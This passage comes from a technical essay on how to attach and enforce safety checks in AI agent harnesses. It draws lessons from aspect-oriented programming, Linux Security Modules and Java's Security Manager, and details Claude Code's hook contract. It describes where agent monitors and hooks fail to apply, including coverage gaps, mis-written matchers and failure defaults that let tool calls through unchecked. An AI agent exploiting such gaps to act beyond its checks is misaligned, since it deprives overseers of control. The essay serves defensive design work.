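1. The monitor keeps a map of the items in the harness and of the groups that might affect each other. A group can have more than two members.
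2. When an update adds an item, software proposes new groups from the nearby part of the map, and a small language model discards the implausible ones.
3. While the agent works, the monitor records which items play a part in the current decision.
4. If every member of a group is in use, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect.

They compared the monitor with two published methods that test updates in advance, and with a checker that examined every action:

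| Method | AgentDojo failures left | Agent-SafetyBench failures left | Agent Security Bench failures left | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 | |
| Retest the whole harness after each update | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 |
| Test selected updates | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80–140 |
| Zhang and colleagues' monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 |

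The monitor called the checker for only 20% to 34% of actions, which made it much faster than checking them all. However, the checker applied the same criteria that the tests used to define a failure. The results therefore show how well the monitor chooses when to call the checker, but not whether a company could write a checker that recognises a harm nobody had defined in advance. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many tasks agents completed without protection, so it is unclear how much useful work the monitor prevented.

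Checking every action left the fewest failures, but it was much slower than the monitor, and the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks on all three test sets (58.6% against 59.2% on AgentDojo, for example). The delay presumably came from using a language model as the checker. AgentSpec's rules, which are ordinary code, took a few milliseconds. If a company can write its rule as code, it can run the rule on every action and doesn't need a map of combinations.

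### One rule, but not one review per change

Yu's results favor separating checks from tools, while those of Zhang and colleagues show a risk of doing so. In ZeroClaw, many programmers wrote the same check by hand, and their versions disagree. The remedy is to take the check out of the tools and keep it in one place. People can then review the rule, the tools and the prompts separately, which is much of the appeal of aspects. But separate review did not catch the failures Zhang and colleagues found, because each update was acceptable when examined alone.

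Companies can still keep each rule in one place, but they should apply it to the action in its final form, using up-to-date definitions. For the office agent, the harness would replace "accounts" with the actual addresses just before sending, and compare each address with the staff list. The bookkeeper would then count as an outsider, whichever updates had led to the email. The rule would still have to recognise customer data in the text, so it would still need information about where the text came from.

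The definitions also need protection. Anderson required that a reference monitor be tamperproof, and a harness that can edit the staff list can alter what the rule permits without changing the rule itself. If only the bank's staff could add people to `authorize_group`, no update to the prompt could have given Bob access. But an agent that can never add a contact is less useful, so a company may prefer to let the agent propose changes for a person to approve.

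Gemini CLI already handles some of its agent's long-term learning this way. A second agent reads finished sessions and puts suggested skills in an inbox, and the user decides which ones to keep. But a user who reviews the inbox one item at a time is again approving each change separately. Most people would accept "Add the bookkeeper to the accounts group" because it looks harmless. To decide well, they would need to know what the change permits in combination with everything already in place. In this case, the bookkeeper would start receiving a list of the company's largest customers.

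## Hook points agreed in advance

Developers can also prepare a program for checks before anyone knows which checks it will need. They provide hook points, which are places where outside code may attach, and promise to keep them as the program changes. If the office agent's developers had promised that every outgoing message would pass through one named hook point, renaming `send_email` would not have disabled `CustomerDataRule`, because whoever renamed the function would have had to keep the hook point working.

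### Crosscutting interfaces

Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues, who distinguished the four degrees of obliviousness, proposed writing such promises down as crosscutting interfaces. A crosscutting interface is a separate file with named pointcuts and rules for the programmers on both sides. One for the office agent might look like this:

```
aspect OutgoingData {
  /* Tool authors: send text out of the company only through functions
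     whose names begin with "send_", and pass them the final recipient
     and the complete text.
     Check authors: let the call through unchanged or refuse it. */
  public pointcut leaving(String to, String text):
    call(String OfficeTools.send_*(String, String)) && args(to, text);
}
```

A check then refers to `OutgoingData.leaving` instead of a function. If the developers change the naming scheme, they update this one pointcut, and every check that uses it keeps working. They could make `post_to_web` comply with the rule by renaming it, for example to `send_to_web`, but they could make `run_shell` comply only by removing its network access.

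Sullivan and colleagues compared this approach with oblivious design in HyperCast, their networking program. The oblivious version had trouble with events that happened partway through a function, where AspectJ has no join point. At some join points, an aspect could not get the data it needed. Some related functions also shared no naming pattern, so a pointcut had to list them one by one. A long list is workable, but the other two problems require changes to the base program. The Berkeley DB team had to make similar changes. In such cases someone still prepares the program for aspects, but only after it is finished and without an agreement to keep the changes.

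The comparison favoured agreed rules, but it covered only one program, and part of the argument for them relied on an economic model of the value of future flexibility. A crosscutting interface keeps feature obliviousness, since a tool author can follow the rule without knowing whether a log or a data policy depends on it. It also requires no annotations in the tools' code. But it gives up designer obliviousness, because somebody has to think about outgoing data while designing the tools.

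### Open modules

Jonathan Aldrich proposed letting each module decide which of its join points outside aspects may use. *Adding Open Modules to AspectJ* (Ongkingco, Avgustinov and colleagues, 2006) explains that a maintainer who lists a join point in the module's interface promises to keep it. Outside aspects can't attach to the module's other join points. Aldrich designed this for a small functional language, and Ongkingco and colleagues extended it to the whole of AspectJ.

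In their main example, a drawing program has a function `translate` that moves a figure, and an aspect records each call so that the user can replay the moves. A developer later allows figures to contain other figures, so `translate` now calls itself for every inner figure. The aspect records those calls too, and the replay list fills with duplicates. An open module prevents this:

```
module FigureModule {
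  class Figure;
  advertise: call(Figure Figure.translate(int, int));
}
```

A maintainer writes `advertise` to let outside aspects hook into only the calls that come from outside the module. To include internal calls, the maintainer writes `expose`, and can limit this access to certain aspects. A `friend` declaration gives a named aspect access to everything in the module.

A module that only lists its join points keeps the same degrees of obliviousness as a crosscutting interface, but one that also names `CustomerDataRule` as a friend gives up some feature obliviousness, because its maintainer then knows which check to expect. In return, the order of the friends determines the order in which their advice runs. Ongkingco and colleagues proved that, under some natural conditions, their modules create no ordering conflicts.

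The maintainer of an open module can hide join points that a safety check needs. Ongkingco and colleagues show a module that exposes nothing, which keeps one application's aspects from disturbing code that other applications share. If the office agent's developers wrapped `OfficeTools` in such a module, `CustomerDataRule` would stop matching, just as it would after a rename. Ongkingco and colleagues also describe a construct that lets someone expose more join points in an existing module and take over responsibility for maintaining the extra ones. They intended it for debugging, but a company's security staff could use it for a rule that has to apply everywhere.

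### Why Linux put its hooks inside the kernel

Linux's developers had to choose between attaching checks from outside and building in places for them. At a developers' meeting in 2001, the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its system for stricter access control. Several other groups had written competing systems, mostly as modifications to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, preferred a general framework that would support all of them. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework.

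A group could already add checks without modifying the kernel. Programs request services from the kernel, such as opening a file, through system calls, and the kernel keeps a table of the functions that handle them. Outside code could replace entries in this table with wrappers that ran a check first. Kernel developers didn't have to prepare anything, and the table covered every request from every program.

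Wright and colleagues rejected this method because the wrapper runs too early. When a program asks to open `report.txt`, the wrapper has only the name. It can look up the file and approve it, but the kernel will then look up the name again, and by that time another program may have changed the name to refer to a secret file. The wrapper also repeats work the kernel is about to do, and may lack information the policy needs.

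Linux Security Modules (LSM) therefore has hooks inside the kernel, after the kernel has found the actual file and just before it uses it. A company that compares an email's final addresses with its staff list, instead of trusting the group name "accounts", is applying the same principle. In simplified form, the code for creating a directory looks like this:

```
error = ordinary_checks(parent, name)
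if error: return error

error = security.mkdir(parent, name, mode)
if error: return error

create_directory(parent, name, mode)
security.post_mkdir(parent, name, mode)
```

The security module supplies the two functions that begin with `security`. The call to `mkdir` can block the request, while `post_mkdir` can only record information about the new directory. The designers gave this operation its own hook because a hook in the kernel's existing general permission check would not have received the new directory's name or the type of operation.

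The framework also helps with the information condition. It gives modules an empty field for storing labels in the kernel's records of programs, files, network packets and other objects. The kernel's developers didn't have to know what the labels would mean. But some objects already exist when a module starts, so the module's author has to decide whether to ignore them, label them all at the start or label each one when a program next uses it.

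### What the framework left out

Most LSM hooks can only deny actions that the kernel would otherwise allow. If the kernel's ordinary rules already forbid an action, the kernel returns an error without calling the module. A mistake in a module is therefore less likely to grant access that the kernel would have denied. But a company that used a module to log every attempt would miss those that the ordinary rules had stopped.

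Wright and colleagues considered moving all of Linux's access decisions into modules, which would have allowed a module to overrule any of them. They decided against it because the decisions were mixed up with error handling and other code, and extracting them would almost certainly have introduced security bugs. They did move most of one existing mechanism into an optional module, because Torvalds had required it. This mechanism divides the administrator's powers into smaller privileges. The kernel already called a single function for it in more than 500 places, so the designers could redirect that function without changing code throughout the kernel.

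The framework's designers also left the independence condition to module writers. No general method exists for combining arbitrary security policies, so the framework dealt with only one main module. That module determined whether to admit others, when to call them and how to combine their results.

In tests, the framework added at most 0.3% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. A web server accepted about 5–7% fewer connections per second, mainly because of the hooks in the network code. With SELinux loaded, it accepted about 16% fewer on one processor and 21% fewer on two. People who didn't want SELinux avoided most of that slowdown, which made the hooks easier for other Linux developers to accept.

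### Looking for missing hooks

The table of system calls is a single list that anyone can inspect, but LSM's hooks are spread through the kernel. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) pointed out in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that this makes it harder to verify that the hooks cover everything. They built tools that observe the kernel as it runs. These tools can only find faults on paths that the test programs use, so the researchers also tried static analysis.

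Their method treats authorisation as part of a variable's type. A variable that refers to a sensitive object, such as a file, starts as "unchecked". After a hook has approved the object, the analysis replaces the variable with a "checked" one. Functions that read or change such objects accept only checked variables. An existing tool follows calls between functions and reports an error wherever an unchecked variable reaches one of these functions.

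The analysis of the file system, memory management, networking and communication between programs produced 524 errors. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that need no authorisation because they only set up an object or count how many programs are using it. After the researchers identified these functions by hand and excluded them, 126 errors remained.

One of the errors led to an attack that worked. A program refers to its open files by number, and it can ask the kernel to lock a file so that other programs can't lock it at the same time. The attack used two threads of one program:

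1. The first thread asks to lock file number 3, which is the program's own file.
2. The kernel looks up number 3, and the hook approves the lock on that file.
3. The second thread makes number 3 refer to a different file.
4. The kernel looks up number 3 again and locks the different file, which no hook has approved.

The designers had put the hooks inside the kernel to avoid this kind of race. Linux without LSM was not vulnerable, because its own check came after the second lookup. The programs `login` and `su`, which give users access to accounts, try to lock a file that anyone can read, so an attacker could have interfered with them. LSM's developers fixed the fault. Tests with ordinary programs would probably have missed it, because such programs don't normally change which file a number refers to in the middle of a request.

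The analysis also found a gap that the developers decided to keep. Once Linux has mapped a file into a program's memory, the program can read it without further requests. The hook that checks each read doesn't run, so the program can keep reading the file after an administrator withdraws permission. This falls short of complete mediation. The developers replied that the check on each read was optional and not meant for mapped files, and they documented the exception.

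The researchers could automate much of this work because each hook is an explicit call with a known meaning. They still had to specify which objects were sensitive, and their tool could miss errors when a program took an object from inside another one. Hooks also need maintenance after verification. A note on a later repair to the Linux kernel's file-handling code (*fs*) describes a hook that ran even when the kernel hadn't made the change the hook was supposed to record. Simultaneous requests could also leave the security module's records inconsistent with the kernel's.

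### Java's Security Manager

Java had hook points for security from its first release. Web browsers of the time downloaded small Java programs called applets, and the Security Manager stopped them from reading the user's files or using the network freely. Code in Java's standard library consulted it before sensitive operations, typically like this:

```
SecurityManager sm = System.getSecurityManager();
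if (sm != null) {
    sm.checkPermission(...);
}
```

An application could install its own Security Manager, so Java's developers did not need to know its policy in advance. The policy was in one place, but the calls to it were scattered through the library. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a formal proposal to phase out the Security Manager, says this arrangement was feasible when the library had only eight packages.

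The library grew quickly, and Java 1.2 extended the controls from applets to all code. As a result, more than 1,000 functions had to check for permission and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, according to Mullan and Buckley in *JEP 486*, the later proposal to disable the Security Manager permanently. Functions had to raise their privileges because the Security Manager examined the permissions of all the code that had led to an operation. For example, a program without permission to read files might ask for the local time. The library then had to assert its own permission to read its time zone file, whatever the program's permissions were. Java's developers reviewed every change to these functions with the Security Manager in mind.

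Few people used the result. Mullan blamed three features of the design:

- A developer had to grant every permission that an application needed. A company that only wanted to restrict which files an application could read also had to list all its other sensitive operations.
- A library's author could not simply document the permissions that the library needed. Applications that used the library normally needed the same permissions, unless its author wrote more complicated code to prevent this.
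- The checks were often unacceptably slow, so Java left them off by default, which gave developers even less reason to support them.

Many developers granted all permissions because it was easier. Browsers had also stopped running applets, and the Security Manager couldn't address 19 of the 25 entries on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds of software weakness. Many current attacks use malicious data instead of malicious programs, and a rule about which code may open a file does little to stop them.

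Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and began to warn anyone who enabled it. Mullan and Buckley reported hardly any discussion of the warnings and took this as evidence that almost nobody depended on the Security Manager. They gave no count of users, and the change they were arguing for would save their colleagues work. However, the makers of several well-known tools had also dropped support for it. Java 24 then disabled it permanently. A program that tries to start with a Security Manager now stops with an error, and one that tries to install it later gets an exception. Losing a check this way is much safer than losing it because a pointcut silently matches nothing, since the program's owner finds out immediately.

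### Losing the hooks as well as the policy

Some applications used the Security Manager only as a hook point. Development tools, for example, used it to stop a plugin from calling `System.exit`, which would shut down the whole tool. Mullan had considered keeping the hooks for such uses and removing the rest. Mullan and Buckley reported that Java's developers had since built and evaluated several replacements, but supported none of them because the uses were too varied. The developers were "unwilling to maintain an arbitrary number of API interception points" indefinitely.

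Mullan and Buckley instead recommended analysing or rewriting the program's code, for instance as Java loads it. Their example replaces calls to `System.exit`. This is weaving, so after almost 30 years of designed hook points, Java's developers were recommending a return to the oblivious method. Weaving should work well for `System.exit`, because it is a public function whose name Java's developers are unlikely to change. But it does not defend against hostile code, which, according to Mullan and Buckley, also had countless ways around the Security Manager's interception.

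To restrict whole applications, they recommended containers and the operating system's own controls. These controls differ between operating systems, and one developer objected on a mailing list that relying on them would destroy the platform independence the team had chosen Java for. Bateman (2024) replied in *New candidate JEP* and again suggested intercepting the calls.

LSM has lasted better. Nearly two decades after LSM was introduced, *MP 4*, a University of Illinois programming assignment, listed AppArmor, LoadPin and several other security modules in the mainstream kernel. One likely reason is that LSM's designers began with groups that already had working security systems and wanted somewhere to attach them, while most Java applications never used the hooks that Java's developers maintained. LSM also restricts programs from inside the kernel, which an ordinary program can't modify,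 while the Security Manager ran in the same process as the code it restricted. It isn't certain that either difference explains why LSM survived, but a company should ask how many others rely on a hook point before building an important check on it.

### What agent harnesses promise

Anthropic publishes a detailed contract for Claude Code's hooks and is fairly open about where they don't apply. The harness developer chooses where hooks can run and outsiders supply the checks, as with LSM. But a hook can be a script, a web service, a tool on an outside server or a language model, so it can fail in more ways than a function inside the kernel.

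#### Order

When several Claude Code hooks match an event, they run in parallel. No hook can prevent another from starting, so a slow approval can't keep a policy check from running, as one did in DeepSeek Harness. But a hook can't rely on another having finished. Some hooks can rewrite a tool's arguments, so if one removes phone numbers from an email while another looks for customer data, the second presumably examines the original text.

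LangChain runs middleware in an order set by the developer's list. Functions that run before a model call go from first to last, and those that run after it go from last to first. Wrappers around a tool call are nested, with the first on the list outermost. A developer can therefore list the customer-data rule after a wrapper that lets an operator edit the email, so that the rule checks the edited version. But if someone later adds a wrapper further down the list that changes the email again, the rule won't check that change.

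#### Coverage

Claude Code runs the same events in its terminal, desktop and cloud versions. They also apply to subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. But the contract has exceptions that matter to a check's author:

- A hook on the tool that loads a skill runs when the model calls that tool, but not when the user types the skill's name. A separate event covers the typed command.
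- Claude Code has a second tool that can start shell commands, called Monitor. Since version 2.1.314, a hook for the ordinary shell tool also runs on these commands and can refuse them. It can't approve or rewrite them.
- Cloud sessions don't read the settings file on the user's own computer, so a hook defined only there doesn't run.
- One source of skills can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session. A skill that exceeds the limit still runs, but without any of its hooks.

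Matchers are also easy to get wrong. `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools on a server called `memory`, because the harness treats it as a complete name. The correct pattern is `mcp__memory__.*`. The pattern `Edit.*` also selects `NotebookEdit`.

Company administrators can install hooks that users can't switch off, even by disabling all hooks in the ordinary settings, and can block hooks from most other sources. This helps with the question of control that Xia and colleagues raised, but Anthropic can still change the contract in a later version.

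#### Information

Before a tool call, the harness sends the hook the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the call. If a subagent made the call, the harness also identifies the subagent. These fields do not record where the text in an argument came from, so `CustomerDataRule` would still need labels. The harness has no equivalent of LSM's empty fields, so a company that wanted to label each document would have to store the labels itself.

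The hook for a tool call also doesn't receive the model's name. To apply stricter rules to a new model, a company would need another hook that runs whenever the model changes and records the new name.

#### Failure

By default, most failures of a hook allow the tool call to continue. In version 2.1.295, Anthropic added a setting, `onFailure: "block"`, that changes this for scripts and web services. For a script that runs before a tool call, the results are:

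| What happens to the script | By default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| It ends with code 2 | call blocked | call blocked |
| It ends with code 0 and no output | normal permission rules apply | normal permission rules apply |
| It ends with code 1 and no output | hook doesn't stop the call | call blocked |
| Its file is missing | hook doesn't stop the call | call blocked |
| It runs out of time | hook doesn't stop the call | call blocked |
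| It prints a malformed decision | hook doesn't stop the call | call blocked |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make because programmers conventionally use code 1 to report failure. If a script finds customer data but ends with code 1, the email isn't blocked, and the user may see the error notice only after it has been sent.

The default is reasonable for a hook that tidies code or writes a log, since a fault there shouldn't stop people from working. For a safety check, it contradicts the principle of fail-safe defaults, and the company has to remember to change it. Some kinds of hook don't have this setting. For example, if a check is a tool on an outside server and that server is disconnected, the call continues without the check.

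On Windows, the default depends on whether a program called Git Bash is installed. Without it, a failed script hook can block the tool call. If an employee later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, and the company has not set `onFailure`, the same failure no longer blocks the call, even though nobody has edited the hook, the harness or the policy.

A LangChain wrapper fails differently because it is around advice. If it crashes before calling the handler, the tool never runs. A wrapper that catches its own errors and calls the handler anyway would remove this protection, and one that never returns would stall the agent.

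To test what happens when the script fails, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run a harmless command while the script's file is missing. The harness should block the command. A company that relies on this blocking should repeat the test on each type of computer its employees use and after each update to the harness.
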